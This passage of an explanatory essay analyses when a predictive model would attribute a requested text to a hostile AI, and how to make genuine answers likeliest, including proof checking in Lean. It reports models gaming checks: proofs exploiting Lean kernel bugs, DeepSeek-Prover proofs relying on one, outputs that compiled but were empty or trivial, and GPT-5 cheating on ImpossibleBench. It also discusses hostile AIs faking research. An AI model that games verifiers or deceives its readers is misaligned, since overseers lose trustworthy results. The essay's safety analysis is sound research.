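Let q be the probability, before anyone imposes a condition, that a hostile AI exists and wants to write the text. Let h be the chance of getting a text that meets the condition if no such AI exists. For simplicity, we ignore parodies and mistakes, so h covers only honest work by people or by trustworthy AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the hostile AI knows what people will ask for and can arrange the world to match, so it meets the condition with a probability of about 1. The formula for posterior odds then gives the odds of a hostile author against an honest one as

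q / [(1 − q) × h]

which is roughly q/h when q is small. The hostile AI therefore becomes the more likely author once h falls below q. The table uses an invented q of 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

| Chance of honest production | Surprisal of honest production | Chance that the author is hostile | Total surprisal of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 9% | 9.8 bits |
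| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 50% | 12.3 bits |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 99% | 13.3 bits |

The total surprisal never exceeds 13.3 bits, however extraordinary the request, because the hostile AI alone contributes a probability of 1 in 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues describe q as the lowest probability a request can safely have. The argument has the same structure as Jaynes's account of Mrs Stewart's card guesses, in which a deceiver could produce any score as easily as a real telepath.

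Arbitrary details in a request can also raise the odds of a hostile author. Requiring a serial number that ends in eleven particular binary digits would not change the odds of a sound proof over a flawed one. But a hostile AI that anticipated the requirement would make sure its document had the right number, while only one honest document in 2,048 would have it by chance. The requirement would therefore multiply the odds of a hostile author by 2,048. Lucassen and Hubinger advise using the broadest condition that will produce the desired result.

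The relevant probabilities are the model's, and the person writing the prompt may not know them. Somebody might think a war is fairly likely and include it in a prompt, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it a probability near zero. Hubinger and colleagues think that one could ask the model for its probabilities of future events, but that this would be much harder for imagined versions of the present.

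If one hostile text could be disastrous, even a 9% chance of a hostile author is alarming, so a request isn't safe just because an honest author is more likely. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest comparing the risk with the best alternative. If, as they assume, a hostile text means total failure and an honest one succeeds, a person whose other plan has a 10% chance of success should never accept more than a 90% chance of a hostile author. At that limit, h is one-ninth of q. They add that nobody should need to go near this limit, and that doing so would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

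### How the date changes the floor

q depends on the date of the predicted text, because it covers hostile AIs that might appear before then as well as any that already exist. If AI systems keep becoming more powerful, a text from 2050 has a higher q than one from next year, so a less improbable request is enough to make a hostile author likely. Lucassen and Hubinger expect that a prediction covering a thousand years would probably include a hostile AI even with hardly any conditions, while one covering ten years might not.

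However, an earlier date also leaves honest researchers less time. Suppose that moving the date ten years later makes a hostile AI 100 times as likely and an honest solution 1,000 times as likely. The odds of an honest solution rather than a hostile AI then become ten times better, but they would become ten times worse if the two factors were swapped.

For any future date, q is at least the probability that a hostile AI exists today. That probability might be considerable by the time anyone has a model capable of such predictions, if only because the training data won't fully show what other AI companies have built. Developers could lower this minimum by training a model only on data up to some past year and having it predict the years between then and the present. The minimum would then be set by the probability that a hostile AI existed at that time. But this would leave less training data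 and limit what people could ask.

Researchers could also train a model on recent data and ask it about an imagined past, such as a 2020 with a nuclear war. The training data would show that no such war happened. The model might predict what would have followed, but it might also infer that the text is fiction or that a hostile AI has tampered with the record.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is dangerous to predict a future in which hostile AIs are likely to exist, and fairly safe otherwise. Unless people can find conditions under which this does not hold, the method works only where things would have gone well anyway.

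### Feeding results back and running many predictions

A user who wants decades of research might ask for one year of progress, present the result to the model as research that exists today, and then ask for another year. But a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each addition has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing honestly, the chance of all of them appearing honestly is 1 in 10,000 after two additions and 1 in a million after three. The chance that a hostile AI already existed and faked everything stays at 1 in 10,000 throughout. Given that the research exists, the probability that its author is hostile is therefore about 1% after one addition, 50% after two and 99% after three.

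This can't continue indefinitely, because at some point the model should conclude, correctly, that the research came from a predictive model like itself. Hubinger and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since the model may also think the predictor most likely to have produced the research is a hostile one.

The alternative is to divide the problem into parts and predict each separately. Suppose a solution needs two independent ideas, each with an honest probability of 1 in 1,000. A single request for both has an honest probability of one in a million, so the author is almost certainly hostile. With two separate requests, each has a 9% chance of a hostile author, and the chance that at least one text is hostile is 17%. The formulas that Lucassen and Hubinger give for a two-step plan imply that separate requests are safer when the two honest probabilities add up to less than about 1. For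 two easy steps, a single request is slightly safer, because it gives a hostile AI only one opportunity. Splitting is possible only if neither part needs the other's results.

The risk of getting a text from a hostile author grows with the number of requests. If each request independently has a 1% chance of producing such a text, the chance of at least one in 100 requests is 63%. In general, if the chance per request is p, a user can expect the first hostile text after about 1/p requests.

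The risk grows more slowly with repeated requests if the outcomes are correlated. The model may have enough information to determine whether hostile AIs exist even if the user doesn't. In that case, either all the texts it predicts have hostile authors or none do, and the user's 1% risk stays at 1% however many requests there are. Each request adds a separate risk when the model itself is uncertain. Lucassen and Hubinger warn that a hostile AI could hide all trace of itself from the internet, which would keep the model uncertain and make its predictions less correlated.

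### Whether a hostile AI could meet any condition

In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Adam Jermyn points out that the result depends heavily on the assumption that the hostile AI can anticipate any condition. If it has to guess and is right with probability p, the odds become about pq/h instead of q/h. Hubinger and colleagues accept this in a footnote and note that the floor falls in proportion to p. If p were 1 in 100, the floor in the example would drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

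Jermyn suggested that people could keep p low by choosing their condition at random. If ten strategies worked about equally well, the AI would have at most a one in ten chance of preparing for the one they chose.

Lucassen replies that this gains nothing over a less demanding condition. Suppose four useful events each have an honest probability of 1/8, and only one of them can happen. Conditioning on one particular event multiplies the odds of a hostile author by eight. If the user picks one of the four at random, the AI guesses right a quarter of the time, so the odds only double. But one of the four happens with probability 1/2, so conditioning on "one of these four events happens" also doubles the odds. If each event had a probability of 1/4, random choice would leave the odds unchanged, but one of the four would be certain to happen anyway.

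Jermyn accepted this and concluded that people should use the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen wanted a proof before giving up on random choice, since it might help in more complicated cases. The result does generalise, at least to mutually exclusive events. If the user picks each event with a chance proportional to its honest probability, the odds of a hostile author rise on average by a factor of one over the events' total honest probability, as they do for the broader condition.

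This reply deals only with random choice. An AI might also fail to meet a condition because it isn't powerful enough or has misjudged what people in another world would ask for. Nobody has estimated how likely such failures are, so p could be close to 1 or far below it. Assuming p is 1 is a reasonable precaution, but it may overstate the danger.

### Milder worlds and stranger ones

A model may infer a world like ours with more advanced research. That possibility offered no protection against parody. How well it protects against a hostile AI depends on how q compares with m, the probability of a more advanced world that would readily produce the text honestly. Since h can't fall much below m, the chance of a hostile author can't rise much above q/(q + m). If q is 1 in 10,000, this limit is 9% when m is 1 in 1,000, but 99% when m is 1 in a million.

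People disagree about how to compare such worlds. In his post, Jermyn proposes a prompt in which humanity bans AI capabilities research in 2000, restricts powerful chips and spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem. In the year 4000, researchers complete a textbook with a solution. This world is extremely unlikely, but Jermyn argues that if it has no AI, people must have written the textbook.

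In the discussion below the post, one side imagined that a powerful religion that distrusts computers might explain such a world. The other side feared that the most likely explanation for such a strange history was a hostile AI that had taken over and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people elsewhere would predict it and copy the results. The second side argued that we assume our present world is safe, but a future that is very unlikely to follow from it gets more of its probability from other pasts, which may not be safe.

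This shows that unlikely futures depend more on unusual pasts, but not that those pasts mostly contain hostile AIs. A religious movement and a hostile AI both start with a low probability. The movement might also fail to maintain the ban for two thousand years, whereas the AI would succeed if it is as capable as the argument assumes. The AI is therefore the more likely explanation unless the movement's starting probability is higher by enough to offset this advantage.

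The worried side also appealed to an older argument about an ideal predictor that favours explanations with short computer programs. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that the shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour might describe another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If they have different values, they could alter the simulation to influence the prediction. The other side replied that a language model gets its probabilities from its training data, not from the length of programs. They also asked why a hostile AI should be the more probable explanation, but nobody in the thread answered.

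A later post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the part about short programs isn't essential. If so, the reply about training data may not answer the worry. But we would still have to estimate the probabilities for any particular model, and we can't get them from a general argument.

### Limits of the predictor

A model can predict that a text's author is a hostile superintelligence without being able to write like one, just as it can attribute a chess game to a machine without being able to play that well. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a poor imitation could still be dangerous. They compare the model to a human researcher who is trying to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human intelligence.

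The comparison shows that the advice would be untrustworthy, but not that it would be as harmful as advice from an actual hostile AI. A weak model may predict that a hostile author would hide a flaw in the textbook but be unable to hide one from an expert. Its imitation would then be no more dangerous than an ordinary fake. The danger should grow with the model's ability. Asking for work beyond that ability adds risk without improving quality.

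One participant in Jermyn's discussion objected that no model could simulate the whole planet for thousands of years. The reply was that "simulation" meant only predicting observations as if they came from a simulation. Calculating the floor doesn't require a detailed simulation either, since a model could give a hostile author a high probability without working out how that author came to power.

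The model also needn't be hostile itself. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger considers it increasingly unlikely that training a model to predict text would by itself give the model coherent, harmful goals. But a model with no goals beyond accurate prediction could still predict what a hostile author would write, as a historian can reconstruct a tyrant's speech. Evidence that the model's own goals are harmless therefore doesn't rule out this risk.

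### Evidence about attribution

If the argument is right, a model should increasingly attribute a text to an AI as the requested quality rises, and beyond some level to an untrustworthy AI. No experiment appears to have tested this. The closest studies examine how models identify authors or judge texts based on who wrote them.

The argument assumes that models can infer who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that models' ratings of their familiarity with an author, from 0 to 3, strongly predicted how accurately they could name that author. One model's ratings also predicted another's accuracy. A model might therefore recognise a well-known writer from style alone. But a hypothetical hostile AI has no published work, so a model would have to identify it in some other way, such as from how difficult the text was to produce.

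In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote texts. The models then did two tasks: judging whether they had written a text themselves, and choosing its author from a list of all ten. Every candidate was an AI, so the choices can't show whether better writing makes a model more likely to suspect a machine instead of a person.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) concerns the opposite influence, how a text's supposed author affects how good it seems. According to earlier work it cites, people find arguments less convincing when they know an AI wrote them, and the same music less moving when they believe a machine composed it. Yet readers who didn't know the source preferred AI-written poems to those of acclaimed poets. A model that learned from people's stated opinions might associate excellence with human authors, even where AI does better work.

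Even a clear shift towards AI authors would confirm only part of the argument. A model could attribute all the best proofs to machines and still treat those machines as no more harmful than chess programs. To test the rest, researchers would need to find out whether the model also predicts that the author will deceive its readers, and whether this changes what the model writes. The only sign of that prediction might be a flaw that readers miss.

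## How to make the genuine answer the likeliest one

No single method makes every alternative to a genuine answer less likely. Knowing that a paper didn't come out on 1 April makes a joke less likely, but not an honest mistake. A proof checker catches the mistake, but it doesn't test whether the theorem is the one the user had in mind.

### Extra observations

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making parody less likely by adding observations. For the alignment textbook, a user could require that the text was online on several different days, that it didn't first appear on 1 April, that reliable newspapers reported it, and that researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. They expect parody to be a minor problem in the long run, because users can keep adding observations until little besides a genuine text fits them.

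A detail makes parody less likely if real textbooks have it more often than parodies do. But every detail that some real textbooks lack also makes the whole condition rarer.

Suppose that one text in 1,000 with this title is a real textbook, one in a million is written by a hostile AI that anticipates and meets every requirement, and the rest are parodies, half of which appear on 1 April. These figures are invented, and the example ignores honest mistakes. Half of the real textbooks have a detailed technical review on another website, compared with one parody in 1,000. One real textbook in ten has signed endorsements, compared with one parody in 10,000. One in 100 of either kind has exactly 412 pages. The table adds these requirements one at a time.

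| Latest requirement | Parody | Real textbook | Hostile AI | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 bits |
| Not published on 1 April | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 1.0 bits |
| Technical review | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| Signed endorsements | 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 14.3 bits |
| Exactly 412 pages | 0.03% | 33% | 67% | 19.3 bits |

The review is 500 times as common among real textbooks as among parodies, and the endorsements are 1,000 times as common, so both are worth requiring. Requiring the page count doesn't change the odds between real textbooks and parodies, but it makes the hostile AI the most likely author.

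The table treats the details as independent, so it overstates how much evidence they provide together. A humorist whose friend has written a mock review can probably get a mock endorsement too. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, since only the signer's private key can produce it and anyone can check it. But a user also needs the researcher's help to put a valid signature in a prompt.

The same detail can help or harm depending on what the model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues consider adding announcements by AI developers that a certain technique solves alignment. The announcement makes success more likely if the model is unsure whether the technique works, but if the model is certain that it doesn't, the announcement is evidence of a mistake or manipulation.

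### Labels for date and source

Developers could also label each training text with its date and web address, so that a user could ask for a text with the Alignment Forum's address and a date in 2030. Hubinger and colleagues report a suggestion to insert the labels at random points in the text. A user could then give the model a text and have it fill in the label, which would show where the model predicts such a text would appear. If it filled in the address of a humour site, the user would know to change the prompt.

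A label makes the genuine answer the likeliest one only if mislabelled documents are rarer than genuine ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to a real post from 2030 appearing in its data, and one in 10,000 to a current joke with that date appearing there. The joke is then 100 times as likely, however clear the label is. If developers made such mislabelled jokes 10,000 times rarer, the real post would be 100 times as likely as the joke.

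Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. False labels in prompts should then be harmless, if the model has learned to predict only its training data. Users can't add labels to a model already trained without them. Labels also do little to prevent honest errors, because researchers post mistaken solutions on the right websites too.

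### What a proof checker certifies

Formal verification deals with honest error much better. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean, and says it verifies programs written in a very simple language. The kernel won't accept a vague appeal to "standard arguments", or a citation of a nonexistent theorem unless the author has assumed that theorem as an axiom. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) remarked that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

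The main limitation is scope. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people might want from a powerful AI.

The kernel also checks a proof against a formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from ordinary language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is right. Another is false because it omits the requirement that the set be non-empty. The third reverses the order of two phrases, so it means only that for each point in the set there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is true of any function, because the same point will do. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

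A mistranslation that makes a theorem trivial is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a model can prove the trivial version immediately. Suppose 1% of formal statements are accidentally trivial and a model always proves them. If it can also prove 90% of the correctly translated statements, as it might with textbook exercises, about 1% of its verified proofs are of the wrong theorem. That share rises to about 99% if it can prove only one in 10,000 correctly translated statements, as it might with famous open problems.

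Something similar happened when Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, solved Erdős's Problem 124 without human help. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*).

### How often formal statements are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation was accepted only if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The most successful system, a GPT-5.2 agent with search tools and access to Lean, produced a statement that compiled 87.2% of the time, but an accepted one only 57.7% of the time. Human reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected,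 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of its statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

One of these concerned a set of matrices that is closed under multiplication and inverses, and should therefore contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity, which makes the formal statement false. Such errors are easy to miss, and the three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

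Many of the errors arose because the agent could revise a statement until it compiled in Lean, and compiling is only a proxy for quality. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 feedback from Lean and no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203, while the number of acceptable translations rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled without being acceptable rose from 9 to 76.

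Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, the only grader for these two models, rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by two other AI models found real errors in only four. Those errors affected 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's. These are minimum figures, because the researchers didn't review the accepted translations and Opus was one of the two reviewers. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

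As translations improve, a rejection becomes weaker evidence of an error. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of the grader's rejections are correct, but if 1% are bad, only 8% of them are correct.

Existing collections of formal problems also contain mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and the software could certify 398 of them as real faults. Half of the certified faults were axioms in a single benchmark, where a model might be able to "prove" a statement by citing it. The same problem can appear in several versions, so these totals are not error rates.

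Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. The researchers chose 20 problems with certified faults, and the two models they tested solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In one of the same benchmarks, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems that nobody could prove as written, and others that were easier than the original problems.

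A translation can also correct a mistake in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. Often, a student's small error prevented the step from compiling, and the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve mistakes. A written proof may therefore be wrong even if its Lean version passes.

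Outside pure mathematics, a proof can be valid but rest on a wrong description of its subject. For *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in formal proofs about games. Lean and a separate audit caught all 12 invalid proofs and all six theorems that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. They caught none of the errors in the games' rules and missed theorems about the wrong goal.

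### Flaws in the checker

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a proof of a false statement, which could then be used to prove any other statement. In 2026, people using AI found several such bugs.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say Kumar's proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. They received a report three days after publication and fixed the bug within an hour.

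The bug could also defeat Comparator, the tool that Adamczewski and Bloom used to check submissions for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Comparator requires a submission to prove exactly the same statement as a trusted copy, permits only approved axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. This prevents many kinds of cheating, but not the kind that exploits a bug in the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

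Comparator was safe from another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and Lean had fixed on 22 July. In September, Lean fixed three more kernel bugs found through adversarial testing with AI. Nanoda isn't a reliable safeguard either, since Lean reports another bogus proof that nanoda also accepted. Flaws outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a fault in how it handles pieces of text.

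These bugs matter much more for faked proofs than for honest errors. A mathematician who confuses two infinities is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model that is rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to trigger it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in older versions of Lean.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three remedies: checking proofs again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in another formal system, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect. A second checker helps most when its faults are unrelated to the first one's.

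### Asking for less

For work that no program can check, Hubinger and colleagues propose limiting how improbable the request is. The user lists requests from most to least probable, measures how good the results are for each, and stops when the results no longer improve.

The researchers accept that asking a model for more than it can do often elicits its best work, but a request at the limit of its ability would elicit work just as good. A request for anything rarer only makes it more likely that something other than human skill explains the text.

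Suppose four requests have honest probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and their results score 5, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10. If a hostile AI would meet each request with a probability of 1 in 10,000, its share of the texts that meet the request is 0.1%, 1%, 9% and 50% respectively. The user should choose the third request, because the fourth raises the risk from 9% to 50% without improving the result. A cautious user might prefer the second, since the third scores only one mark higher and adds eight percentage points of risk.

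The procedure limits how often a user makes excessive requests but doesn't eliminate them. In the example, the user has to make the fourth request to find out that it brings no improvement, and half of the texts that request produces would have a hostile author.

The procedure also needs a reliable way to measure quality. If convincing fakes keep raising the score, the results will seem to improve long after real quality has stopped rising, and the user will continue too far. A temporary plateau could make the user stop too early. Hubinger and colleagues report no trial of the procedure, so it is unknown how often either would happen.

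Above all, the user gives up work that people would be very unlikely to produce, even if the model could produce it. Other methods of conditioning might raise the limit to the best work any group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues think going beyond that would require a different approach.

### Permission to report failure

If a user asks only for a proof, an honest author who fails to find one has nothing to submit. If the user also accepts a report of failure, that author can satisfy the request. On a hard problem, honest failure is far more probable than success, so a report of failure can compete with a fake proof when a sound proof can't.

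Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of writing a sound proof, one in 100 of writing a fake that passes, and one in two of admitting failure. If only proofs are acceptable, 99% of acceptable outputs are fakes. If admitting failure is also acceptable, that share falls to 2%. But fakes are still 100 times as likely as sound proofs, so a submitted proof is no more trustworthy than before. Letting the model admit failure makes submitted proofs more reliable only if it does so mainly when it would otherwise have submitted a fake.

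In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could stop and ask for help. But the altered tasks had no correct answers, so this result can't show how often the option would lead a model to stop on a task it would otherwise have solved.

The size of the drawback depends on how confident a model must be before it answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 problems, 40% for each of another 30, and 2% for each of the remaining 50. The table shows the average results if the model estimates these chances accurately and answers only when they are high enough.

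| Answers if the chance of being right is | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| More than one in three | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| More than one in two | 18 | 2 | 80 |

The first restriction removes 49 wrong answers and one correct one. The next removes only 18 wrong answers and 12 correct ones. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, these thresholds correspond to penalties of half a mark and one mark for a wrong answer.

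Real models can't estimate their chances of success so precisely, but there may be signs that an attempt is likely to fail. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, when the agents had feedback from Lean, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24 steps. Declining to answer after the longest runs would therefore lose about one good translation for every eight failures avoided. The benefit is smaller than this ratio suggests, because some failures didn't compile and a user would have discarded them anyway.

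The best evidence about proofs is Siege's record in the third round of First Proof. But that record doesn't show how many, if any, of the problems it declined Siege could have solved.

A report of failure can also be informative. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean. Three of the statements it was trying to prove were false, but several rounds of AI checking did not catch this. The agent repeatedly left the proofs unfinished and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. The researchers now recommend rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it keep failing.

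### Removing one defect at a time

The simplest way for a model to decline a request is to output nothing, and for some models an empty output is the most probable one even when nobody has offered the option. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the single most probable output of several language models, which is known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) search. A Chinese-to-English translation model's most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and a story-writing model's was empty for 28.7% of inputs.

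Even with perfect training, a model's most likely output can be a bad one. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, which share the total probability of a good abstract. If one training example in a trillion has one of ten bad outputs in place of the abstract, each bad output is far more probable than any particular good one.

To see whether removing empty outputs would expose another defect, the researchers then searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. No other defect appeared, and both models' results were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty output was about five times as probable as the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

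LLaMA-7B, a larger general-purpose model, had more varied defects. Its most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts, and otherwise often repeated the prompt. Guanaco, a chat model based on it, often returned part of the prompt. Exact search could not exclude all these defects at once, so the researchers trained a classifier on a reward model's scores and used it to steer an approximate search. Human raters preferred this search's results 55% of the time and those of an ordinary search 30.5% of the time. But the classifier had learned to recognise quality in general, so this doesn't show what removing the defects alone would achieve.

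The encouraging result therefore comes from small models and very short outputs. It also concerns the single most probable output. People usually sample from today's chatbots, so the total probability of each kind of text matters. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, even though the most probable story has none. Similarly, a proof can go wrong in so many ways that a sampled proof can be very likely to contain an error even if no particular flawed proof is likely.

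In a more recent project, each fix exposed another defect. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system for translating theorems into Lean that initially counted any file that compiled as a success. In the first run, all five files were empty. The developers then required a substantive declaration, and got a file that defined a technical term as "true". As they added further checks, they got a correct definition with no theorem, then a placeholder where the software didn't look for one, and then a theorem that covered only one direction of an equivalence.

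The translation model probably avoided this problem because a good translation was its most probable output after the empty one. In the Lean project, several worthless files seem to have been more probable than a faithful one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that today's best models rarely have this problem with textbook statements, even without filters. A sound proof of a famous open problem is extremely improbable, so a user should expect many defective outputs to be more probable, and should inspect what passes after each new filter.
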